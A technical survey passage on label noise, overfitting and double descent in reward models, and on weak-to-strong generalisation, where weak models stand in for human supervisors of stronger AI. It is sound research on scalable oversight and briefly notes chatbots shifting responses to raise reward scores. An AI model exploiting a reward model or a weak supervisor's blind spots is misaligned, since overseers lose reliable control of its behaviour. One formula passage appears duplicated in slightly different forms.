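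A common way to balance classes is to show examples from the smaller class more often. On CivilComments and CelebA, this helped early in training, but accuracy on the worst group then collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network was trained on the few minority examples in the smaller class so often that it memorised them. Stopping training early seemed to prevent the collapse. The best method on CivilComments was to discard non-toxic comments until they outnumbered toxic ones by three to one, and then show the toxic ones more often. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%.

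### What decides whether growth helps

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers compare different models. Tripuraneni and colleagues' straight line connects models that are all past the interpolation threshold, while Sagawa and colleagues' best reweighted models had not reached it. Making a model larger when it already fits every label could therefore improve it and still leave it worse on the minority group than a small model trained with group labels.

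The features a model relies on matter more. Under the conditions Tang and colleagues study, the strongest directions in the data carry the signal, so a bias towards small weights leads the model to the right features. In Waterbirds, the background is easier to use than the bird and predicts the label most of the time, so the same bias leads the model to rely on the background. Held-out data cannot expose this mistake, because the background predicts the label there too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on held-out data, so choosing the model with the lowest held-out error can mean choosing one that relies more on the spurious feature.

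Label noise can turn a harmless shortcut into a harmful one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained image networks to recognise objects in satellite photographs, where the region of the world was a spurious feature. They compared accuracy on held-out images with accuracy on images without this correlation:

| Training labels | Model fits every label | Relation between the two accuracies |
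|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | rise together |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | yes | one rises as the other falls |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | no | rise together, less closely |

The relation between the two accuracies reversed only when some labels were wrong and the model fit the training data exactly. Early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller width kept some models from an exact fit. The noise rate was extreme, and on coloured digits the two accuracies still rose together when few labels were wrong.

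Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear model. The true signal contradicts a wrong label, so the model can fit that label only by putting weight on irrelevant features. These weights do little harm until a shift consistently pushes the irrelevant features in the direction that flips predictions. Tripuraneni and colleagues keep the inputs centred on zero, which rules out such a push. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with 20% of labels wrong, adding examples raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted inputs, because the model had more wrong labels to fit.

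A model that fits its training data exactly can still avoid this harm. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) proves that a linear classifier can fit noisy, unbalanced data containing a spurious feature and have a worst-group error close to the noise rate, if the developer tunes the loss function suitably and there are enough features.

The training data for reward models and safety classifiers usually contains both noisy labels and spurious features, such as length or the mention of a minority. If a model has fitted the wrong labels, a better held-out score could therefore come with worse decisions on new inputs. A developer can check for this by testing models of several sizes on examples where the suspected feature points to the wrong label, such as friendly comments that mention Muslims.

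## Reward models in training: size, noise and epochs

Reward models learn from labels that would be noisy even if every annotator were careful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response's true reward is 1 point higher than another's, a person picks it with probability σ(1), or 73%, so 27% of labels favour the worse response. With a gap of 3 points, only 5% do, and with no gap the label is random. A network can fit these reversals in its training data only by memorising them, and it cannot predict them on new pairs.

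### How much annotators disagree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained their annotators, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the least accurate ones. Even so, two annotators agreed on only 72% of the comparisons in the training data. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset, so expertise did not remove the disagreement. When researchers talked the comparisons over, they agreed on about 95%.

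*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an even lower figure, about 63%, for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot responses.

An agreement rate gives a rough estimate of label noise. A label is contrary if it goes against the choice most annotators would make. If each annotator gives a contrary label with probability c, two annotators disagree with probability 2c(1 − c). A disagreement rate of 28%, as in the summary data, means 17% of labels are contrary if all pairs are equally hard. If some pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the rest, the figure is 28%. The same calculation gives 24% to 37% for HH-RLHF, if researchers and crowd workers are equally reliable.

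These shares are at least close to, and may be well above, the 20% of wrong labels that produced a clear peak in Nakkiran and colleagues' image experiments. They also limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. On single labels like those in the summary data, a model that always picked the majority's choice would score between 72% and 83%. Training accuracy well above that range would be a sign of memorisation.

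### Larger reward models

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of model size raised held-out accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, or about 11 points from the smallest model to the largest. Each doubling of the data raised it by about 1.1 points. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single annotator.

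The gains were steady, with no sign of a peak, but the experiment didn't test for one. Even the smallest model had about 2,500 parameters per comparison, so none was near a threshold set by parameter count. The study's standard training run also lasted only one epoch, which is probably too short to fit every label. Under Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis, larger models should do better on both sides of the threshold, so a steady gain from size doesn't show which side a reward model is on.

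Later studies found smaller gains. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter one from a newer family. Accuracy rose only slightly, in one case from 80% to 81.2%, and the paper concluded that size was not the main obstacle. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public data sets and found that the larger ones gained less from each doubling of the data. On HH-RLHF, a tenth to a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach over 95% of the final accuracy.

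Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, reached a less favourable conclusion about size. They proved an upper limit on a reward model's error that is the sum of two parts. One comes from the network's inability to represent the true reward and shrinks as the network grows. The other comes from having a finite sample of comparisons and grows with the network. The sum follows the classical U-shaped curve, with no second descent, but it is only an upper limit, and the real error may be far below it.

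Their simulation is more informative because it measures error directly. Each prompt was a list of ten random numbers with two possible responses, and the researchers knew the true reward of both. They drew 16,384 labels from the Bradley–Terry model and trained networks from 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep, repeating each design 50 times. They measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response the network scores higher. As the networks became wider and deeper, regret fell, stayed low over a broad range of sizes, and then rose.

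The largest networks had about 20 million parameters, or 1,200 per comparison. By parameter count they were far past the threshold, yet they did worse than smaller ones. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports a similar final rise in image networks with very noisy labels. Some of the rise in the simulation may instead occur because plain networks with many layers are hard to train.

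Real reward models, by contrast, start from a pretrained language model, and larger language models usually have better features. The gains that Stiennon and colleagues found may therefore come entirely from better pretrained features, not from double descent.

### One epoch or several

Developers commonly train a reward model for a single epoch. Stiennon and colleagues did so, after trying at least seven learning rates. They also trained with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best model, because the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer affected the result.

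Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, gives a strong reason for this practice. The company found that its reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch. It therefore trained them in two stages of one epoch each. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality comparisons that other reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality ones and less than a tenth of the first stage's learning rate.

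Singhal and colleagues saw no such collapse. They trained reward models on three data sets: one with human labels, one with labels derived from votes on a question-and-answer site, and one with automatically generated labels. They trained most of the models for one or two epochs, until held-out accuracy stopped rising. They also trained for five epochs to study how learning progressed, and held-out accuracy did not fall significantly.

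| Training run | Comparisons | Parameters | Highest learning rate | Effect of more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, first stage | 4 million | not stated | 0.00004 | collapse on the second |
| Singhal and colleagues | 18,000 to 100,000 | 7 billion | 0.00001 | no significant fall in five |

Several differences could explain the conflict:

- **Learning rate.** Cohere's was four times as high, which would speed up memorisation. But Cohere averaged each update over 1,024 examples and Singhal and colleagues over only a few, so the two rates are hard to compare. The table also gives the recipe that Cohere adopted, and the runs that collapsed may have used other settings.
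- **Amount of data.** Cohere had at least 40 times as many comparisons. On its own, this should have made memorising them harder, so it points the wrong way.
- **Trainable weights.** Singhal and colleagues appear to have trained their reward models with LoRA adapters of rank 16. In Ma's experiment with a small vision transformer, adapters could not fit the wrong labels until the rank reached about 24. The number would differ for a language model, but a small adapter may have limited memorisation in the same way.
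- **Measure of performance.** Singhal and colleagues tracked accuracy, which ignores how confident the model is. Cohere doesn't specify which measure collapsed.

The choice between accuracy and loss as the measure can make a large difference. Suppose the true gap is 1 for every pair. A reward model that gives every new pair a gap of 1 in the right direction has an accuracy of 73% and an average loss of 0.58, the lowest possible. If further training widens all the gaps to 4, the accuracy is still 73%, but the loss rises to 1.09, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives both responses the same score. Five epochs could therefore greatly increase a reward model's loss without changing its accuracy.

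In Wang and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, the standard reward model's accuracy on the original validation set rose until about 4,500 training steps and then fell. None of these studies varied the learning rate, the data and the number of trainable weights one at a time, so the cause of Cohere's collapse remains unclear.

### Why one epoch may stop short of the threshold

A reward model reaches the interpolation threshold only when it ranks every training pair as labelled, including pairs whose labels go against the common preference. In one epoch, each pair contributes to a single update. A contrary label pushes the scores away from the common preference once, and many other pairs then push them back. The model can rank the contrary pair as labelled only if it learns details specific to that pair and retains them until training ends.

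The first epoch also differs from later ones because every pair is new to the model. The training loss then measures performance on new data, and memorisation cannot lower it unless the data contain duplicates. From the second epoch on, the model can lower its training loss by memorising particular pairs.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many labels reward models fit. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged the ten score gaps for every training pair. For about 25% of the pairs, the average favoured the response that the annotator rejected, although all ten models had trained on those labels. Based on annotator agreement, an estimated 24% to 37% of the labels in this data set are contrary. The models therefore behaved roughly as if they had learned the common preference and memorised few exceptions.

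More epochs do not always change this. Singhal and colleagues averaged each training pair's score gap over the second to fifth epochs and found that most gaps stayed close to zero, meaning the models had learned little about most pairs. When the models were confident, they usually scored the longer response higher, and nearly all their confident mistakes were on pairs where the annotator had preferred the shorter response.

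A smaller data set allowed more memorisation. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict, on a seven-level scale, how strongly annotators preferred one response over another. They used 8,677 examples from the HelpSteer2 data set and an 8-billion-parameter model. After five epochs, the model predicted the exact level for 60% of training examples but only 30% of test examples. It had clearly begun to memorise, though it was far from fitting every label.

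A one-epoch training procedure can fit far fewer noisy comparisons than it receives, so its effective model complexity is well below the size of its dataset. This puts the reward model on the first descent of the error curve, whatever its parameter count. Further epochs would move it towards the peak. Cohere's collapse could be the start of that peak, but it is not evidence that error falls again afterwards, because Cohere changed its recipe to avoid repeating the data.

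### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues tested how well reward models tolerate noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs. They report that performance was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept these shares of their best held-out accuracy:

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
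|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would score 71% of that. A model that kept 78.9% of its best accuracy would score 55%, losing three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while one that kept 95% would score 66.5% and lose less than a fifth.

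The 7-billion-parameter base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy under label noise than both smaller models on all four data sets, so these results give no evidence that larger reward models are more robust to noisy labels. They also do not show that size made the noise more harmful, because the models come from different families and the largest may have had a higher accuracy to lose.

Random reversals do less harm than one might expect because they leave the majority's choice unchanged. If annotators prefer the better response with probability q and a share p of labels is reversed, the label favours that response with probability

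p + (1 − 2p)q

If annotators prefer one response with probability q and a fraction p of labels is flipped at random, the recorded label favours that response with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This stays above one half when q is above 50% and p is below 50%. For q = 73% and p = 30%, it is 59%. A reward model with unlimited data would therefore rank the pair correctly, but with a score gap of 0.37 instead of 1. With limited data, detecting the smaller gap as reliably takes roughly six times as many comparisons.

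As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the models became less confident, as predicted, and their probabilities moved towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, this lowered one model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086. Lower calibration error does not always mean a better judge, since a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has no calibration error.

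Afsharrad and colleagues tested more noise levels, using their seven-level labels. In one experiment, they replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random. Three of the seven levels favour the other response, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of preferences. They trained for five epochs and measured accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, whose prompts come from outside the training data:

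| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy on RewardBench fell each time more labels were replaced, while accuracy on RM-Bench did not fall when the first quarter were replaced. With all labels replaced, the model's accuracy was close to chance on both benchmarks.

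In a second experiment, they moved labels up or down by one level. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even with every label moved. The scale has a tie in the middle, so moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it, which makes this result less surprising. The spread of nearly 4 points also suggests how much results vary between similar runs, so the drop from 84.3% to 80.4% in the table could be partly chance.

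All of these errors were random, unlike annotators' shared blind spots, which can make the majority's choice itself wrong.

The harm from noise also depends on how clearly annotators prefer one response to another. Luo and colleagues measure this with a number α between 0 and 1, which is higher when annotators clearly prefer the best response on most prompts. They prove that regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3 − 2α)), where E is the squared error of the scores. If E is 0.001, this bound is 0.1 times the constant when α is 0 and falls to nearly 0.001 times the constant as α approaches 1. The bound is lower because, when preferences are clear, the reward model can get the scores somewhat wrong and still choose the best response. In their simulation, regret was higher and more variable when between 10% and 80% of the comparisons were made ambiguous.

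### Soft labels, smoothing and flipping

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training rewards ever-wider score gaps, even for a mistaken label. A soft label replaces certainty with a target probability. If the target for the chosen response is t and Δ is its score minus the rejected response's score, the loss becomes

loss = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ)

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals t, so each pair has a finite best gap of log(t/(1 − t)). A target of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.2. Cohere used a target of 0.999 for its most reliable comparisons, which gives a gap of 6.9, and 0.5 for reliable ties, which gives a gap of zero. Label smoothing uses the same loss but applies one target to every pair in a group.

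Soft labels limit how confident the model becomes, but the target for a mislabelled pair still favours the wrong response. Afsharrad and colleagues compared six training methods that use the strength of a preference and found that the benefit of soft labels was inconsistent. On HelpSteer2, soft labels gave the best average RewardBench score with one language model (80.7%) and the worst with two others (72.2% and 69.4%). The researchers' own method, which learns where to place the boundaries between levels of preference strength, came first in three of six combinations of model and data set.

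Wang and colleagues tried to find the mislabelled pairs in their training data. They ranked the pairs by how much higher, on average, their ten reward models scored the response labelled as preferred than the rejected one. They then divided the pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new model on each group alone. On held-out pairs, models trained on either of the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and the rest did better than guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest groups, models trained on them improved markedly.

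As a check, GPT-4 also labelled the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, but on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 and the reward models can share biases, so their agreement does not prove that the annotators were wrong.

A label that favours the worse response isn't always a mistake. If every pair had a true reward gap of 1, annotators labelling honestly would still favour the worse response 27% of the time. If all of those labels were reversed, the data would show no disagreement, and the reward model would learn to be far too confident. Reversing them may improve the ranking of responses while removing the information about how much people disagree.

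The comparison also depends on the validation labels. On the original validation set, the standard reward model beat the versions trained on corrected or softened labels, so a developer with only that set would have rejected the correction. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, the standard model's accuracy fluctuated, and the corrected versions were steadier and better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard model had overfitted the noise.

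Discarding doubtful labels is a simpler remedy, but it did not help Stiennon and colleagues. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, yet leaving them out lowered accuracy. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the others did not help either. These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who selected pairs whose labels were probably wrong, because an unsure annotator is still right more often than not.

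Collecting several labels per pair removes the need to guess which labels are wrong. In the summary data, the majority vote of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair, because that gave them more comparisons for the same effort.

### An experiment that would settle the question

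None of these studies follows a reward model built on a language model from below the interpolation threshold to well past it. The experiment would be fairly cheap and would need about 10,000 comparisons in which no response appears twice, so that an exact fit is possible. Several annotators would label each pair. The training set would use one annotator's label, and the test set would use the majority label.

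The researchers would reverse 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels. They would train pretrained models of many sizes from one family for 1 to 100 epochs, with the same learning rate schedule, no early stopping and several random seeds. The share of reversed pairs that a model ranks according to the reversed label would show how close it is to the interpolation threshold. Accuracy and loss on the test pairs would show whether there is a peak and a second descent. A hundred epochs over 10,000 comparisons is a million training examples, a quarter of the number Cohere used in its first stage.

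A second descent would justify longer training only if the resulting models beat both the same models stopped after one epoch and models with tuned weight decay. Ma's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter news classifier is the closest to this test so far, and its second descent brought almost no gain.

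## Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

In most of the experiments so far, the wrong labels were random. Labels from another model have more regular errors, because a model that misjudges one prompt tends to misjudge similar ones. Many reward models and safety classifiers are trained on such labels. Cohere used other reward models to relabel about 4 million comparisons, and the Qwen team labelled part of its safety data by a vote among its own models. A network can learn a regular error as a rule instead of memorising it example by example, so the double descent curve may be a poor guide to how the network generalises from these labels.

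### Measuring the gain over the supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied training on a weaker model's labels, using the weak model as a stand-in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spans a factor of about ten million. They tested 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

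The reward-model experiment involves three models:

- The **supervisor** is a small model trained on half of the comparisons with human labels.
- The **student** is a larger model trained on the other half, with the supervisor's predicted probabilities as soft labels.
- The **ceiling** is a model of the student's size trained on human labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares their accuracy on test data with human labels:

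PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 75% and the student 61.5%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 1.5/15, or 10%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches the ceiling has 100%. On the reward data, "true" accuracy means agreement with noisy human labels, so a student that corrects an annotator's mistake is marked wrong.

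On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the reward data, students usually recovered about 10% of it, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was almost as large as the student.

### Overfitting within one epoch

The students trained on the reward data for only one epoch. True accuracy typically rose throughout training when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor, but when the student was much larger, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the epoch.

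Burns and colleagues measured the damage by evaluating each student when its true accuracy was highest, instead of at the end of training. This raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward data and by 15 points on the language tasks, where training lasted up to two epochs. In the example above, a 5-point gain in PGR would mean only 0.75 points of accuracy. Picking the best of many noisy measurements slightly overstates these gains.

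This stopping rule needs the true labels, which are meant to be unavailable in this experiment. Without them, a developer can only measure how often the student agrees with the supervisor's held-out labels. That agreement can keep rising while the student copies the supervisor's errors, so the developer can't use it to detect the fall. On the language tasks, stopping by this measure achieved only about a third of the 15-point gain.

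Developers of a judge today could pay for some careful labels. But with 1,000 labels, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a drop of 0.75 points would be hard to detect. Comparing two stages of training on the same items would make the drop easier to see.

### Copied errors and memorised errors

Classical overfitting means memorising individual examples, which cannot lower a student's loss in its first epoch. The student can lower its loss in that epoch by learning to predict the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language experiments with open models, also distinguishes this imitation from overfitting, noting that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0 on test data, whether or not it has overfitted to any single example.

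Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of prompts correctly. If its errors fall at random, most labels for any kind of prompt are still right, and a student with enough data can learn the correct answer everywhere. If the supervisor is wrong on the longest fifth of prompts and right on the rest, a student with enough data learns to reproduce those errors, and its accuracy settles at 80%. Burns and colleagues likewise expect plain training on unlimited weak labels to lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor.

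They tested the difference with linear probes on a set of science questions. Each supervisor could read only some of the activations that the student read, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The students improved little on these supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough to match the supervisors' accuracy, students were far more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that read 300 activations. Students reached about the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

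A more extreme test on the language tasks included the supervisor's answer in every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

In the main experiments, larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors are hard for pretrained models to fit from limited data. They warn that this may not last, because future models trained on human text could be very good at predicting human mistakes.

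In preliminary tests without full tuning, the usual remedies for overfitting (stronger weight decay, low-rank adapters and loss functions designed for noisy labels) brought no significant improvement. On the language tasks, it helped to add a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

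On the reward data, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the responses, ignoring which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on the true labels, the PGR reached between 30% and 40%.

### Why regular errors need not produce a peak

Linear regression makes the contrast exact. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that fits a supervisor's labels exactly, where both are minimum-norm linear models with the same p features. The supervisor's labels are a weighted sum of those features, so from the student's side they contain no noise at all. With m labels, the student recovers the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m directions its examples cover. For isotropic features and a signal strength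 of r², its average excess error is therefore

student's error = r² + (m/p) × (supervisor's error − r²) when m < p

Once m reaches p, the student is an exact copy of the supervisor. The table uses the earlier example, with 1,000 features and a signal strength of 1. It compares labels with random noise of variance 0.25 to labels from a supervisor whose excess error is 0.25.

| Labels | Error with random noise | Error with supervisor's labels |
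|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 990 | 24.76 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Unlike random noise, the supervisor's errors cause no peak at the threshold, and no amount of data removes them.

A student can still inherit an error peak from its supervisor. A supervisor trained on 909 noisy examples, close to its own threshold, has an error of 2.59. A student trained on 500 of that supervisor's labels has an error of 1.80, which is better than the supervisor but worse than always predicting zero. In this isotropic case without penalties, a student does better than its supervisor only when the supervisor does worse than always predicting zero.

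Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add ridge penalties to both the supervisor and the student. They prove that the student cannot outperform the supervisor if the supervisor's penalty was at or above its best value. If that penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty can outperform the supervisor, although a student with more features than labels sometimes cannot.

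When some features vary much more than others, as in real data, the student can outperform its supervisor without any penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that this happens for an intermediate number of labels, because too few carry too little signal and too many pass on the supervisor's noise. If the student also has more features than its supervisor, how much of the supervisor's error it filters out depends on whichever it has fewer of, labels or features. Most reward models have far fewer labels than parameters, so labels would be the limiting factor, and adding more would eventually do harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that past some point, more labels from a teacher model eliminated the student's advantage.

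### Fitting weak labels exactly and still generalising

An exact fit to weak labels need not mean imitation. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a linear classifier can match every label from a supervisor that is barely better than guessing and still approach perfect accuracy on new data. The student in their proof is able to represent the supervisor's errors, so it doesn't succeed merely because it can't copy them. The main conditions are:

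- The features follow a normal distribution, and the true label depends on a single direction along which the student's features vary unusually strongly.
- The supervisor uses a subset of the same features, in which this direction stands out less.
- The student has far more features than weak labels.
- There are enough weak labels, but not too many.

Each weak label contains a little of the true signal. Over many labels, this signal adds up along the strong direction, while the supervisor's errors spread over a huge number of weak directions, as noise does in benign overfitting. In one case that meets the conditions, the supervisor learns from n correct labels and the student has n^2.5 features. As n grows, the student's accuracy tends towards chance if it trains on n^1.05 weak labels, and towards 100% if it trains on n^1.2.

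The result depends on the supervisor's errors not being prominent in the student's features. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor once weak labels greatly outnumber features. They expect the same with fewer labels if the supervisor's mistaken direction is moderately prominent among the student's features. A reward model's preference for length could be an error of that kind, since any language model can distinguish a long answer from a short one.

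### When early stopping is needed

Wu and Sahai's student trains to an exact fit, whereas the students trained on ChatGPT's data did best when stopped early. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) find both behaviours in one model, depending on the amount of data. Their student is a small convolutional network that learns its own features, and the supervisor is a linear one. In their simulation, 40% of inputs contain only an easy signal, 30% only a hard one and 30% both. The supervisor can learn only the easy signal, so it guesses on inputs that lack it and scores 85% overall.

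The inputs with both signals make improvement possible. The supervisor labels them correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from them. The result then depends on the number of weak labels:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted them all and did no better than its supervisor.
- With 2,000, it also fitted them all, and it beat the supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on, while it still disagreed with the supervisor's wrong labels. As training continued and it fitted those labels too, its accuracy fell.

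Oh and colleagues prove the first two outcomes and the early success in the third, but they show the later fall only in experiments. Their explanation is that once the student fits the correct labels well, those labels hardly affect training, so the wrong ones dominate and the student unlearns the hard signal. The student's accuracy often fell and then levelled off at or below the supervisor's, with no second descent in error.

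On altered images of handwritten digits, the student trained without early stopping scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points above it with 1,000 and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the drop in the student's advantage from 1,000 to 2,500 labels is suggestive at best.

The stopping time also matters in random-feature networks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, with a suitable stopping time, the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. With other stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

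### Later reward-model experiments

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six public preference data sets. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. On held-out data from the training source, all six Llama students beat their supervisors, by 1.0 to 4.9 points of accuracy, but only three of the six Qwen students did.

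The PGR of the Llama students ranged from 32% to 146%, far above the 10% on ChatGPT's data. But the ceilings were only about 2 to 5 points above the supervisors, and dividing by so small a gap makes PGR unstable. One Qwen student gained 0.8 points, which gave a PGR of about 1,000%.

The confidence loss that worked well on language tasks left 5 of the 12 students below their supervisors. Le and colleagues got better results with a penalty that keeps the student's final-layer activations close to those of the pretrained model. With this penalty, no student fell below its supervisor on the training source. For a Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 data, the penalty raised the gain from 1.7 to 3.6 points, while early stopping raised it to 2.5. Gains on the training source often did not carry over to other preference data.

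*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a later project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used AI agents to search for better training methods. The researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of Qwen models and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents built on Claude then reached 97% within five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the true test labels without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. The 97% therefore depends partly on access to true labels, as does stopping training at the best true accuracy.

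Some of the gain was real, since the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data after its settings were retuned. Another leading method improved accuracy by 0.5 points on a production-scale model, but this was within the noise.

### What random-label experiments can predict

Experiments with random labels apply to the part of a supervisor's error that the student cannot predict from the input. As in the earlier results, the student should have to memorise these errors to fit them, and more data or a well-chosen penalty should reduce the harm. Averaging several students also helps with these errors, but students with the same supervisor may all learn the same systematic errors, which averaging would not remove.

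The random-label curve also gives the wrong timing for copied errors. It puts the harm near the interpolation threshold, which a one-epoch reward model probably never reaches, yet the students trained on ChatGPT's data got worse within their first epoch. The curve gives no reason to expect recovery later either, because a student that copies its supervisor more exactly moves closer to the supervisor's accuracy.

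A developer can tell the two kinds of error apart with a modest set of trusted labels on new examples, by checking how often the student repeats the supervisor's answer where the supervisor was wrong. A student that has learned the supervisor's rule tends to repeat these wrong answers, while one that has only memorised random mistakes has no particular tendency to do so. If the student repeats more of them as training continues, it is copying the supervisor, even if every score based on the supervisor's labels is still improving.

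## Reward models on new prompts and under optimisation

In use, a reward model scores responses to prompts on new subjects and responses from newer chatbots. When developers train a chatbot against it, the chatbot's responses change further, in whatever way raises the score.

### Larger reward models on new tasks

Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million comparisons. They paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and labelled the one with more net votes as better. All three models came from one family, learned from the same data and saw each comparison once, so differences in training data do not confound the effect of size.

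The researchers then tracked the loss on tests from other sources as training went on:

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic responses | falls | falls | falls |
| Picking the correct answer in mathematics, code and general knowledge | no improvement | falls on some tests, rises on others | falls |
| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | flat or rising | flat or rising | flat or rising |

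More data helped every model detect deceptive responses, but only the largest one improved consistently on questions with a correct answer. On questions of preference, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

Style explains part of the flat result. GPT-4 and users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' responses, tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses. The reward models' scores depended less on length and formatting as the models grew and were trained on more data, so the scores matched these judges' preferences less often. When Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle one on two of the three preference tests. More training data still brought no improvement, and they leave the reason as an open question. Overconfidence alone can't be the cause, because they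 had also rescaled each model's scores for this comparison.

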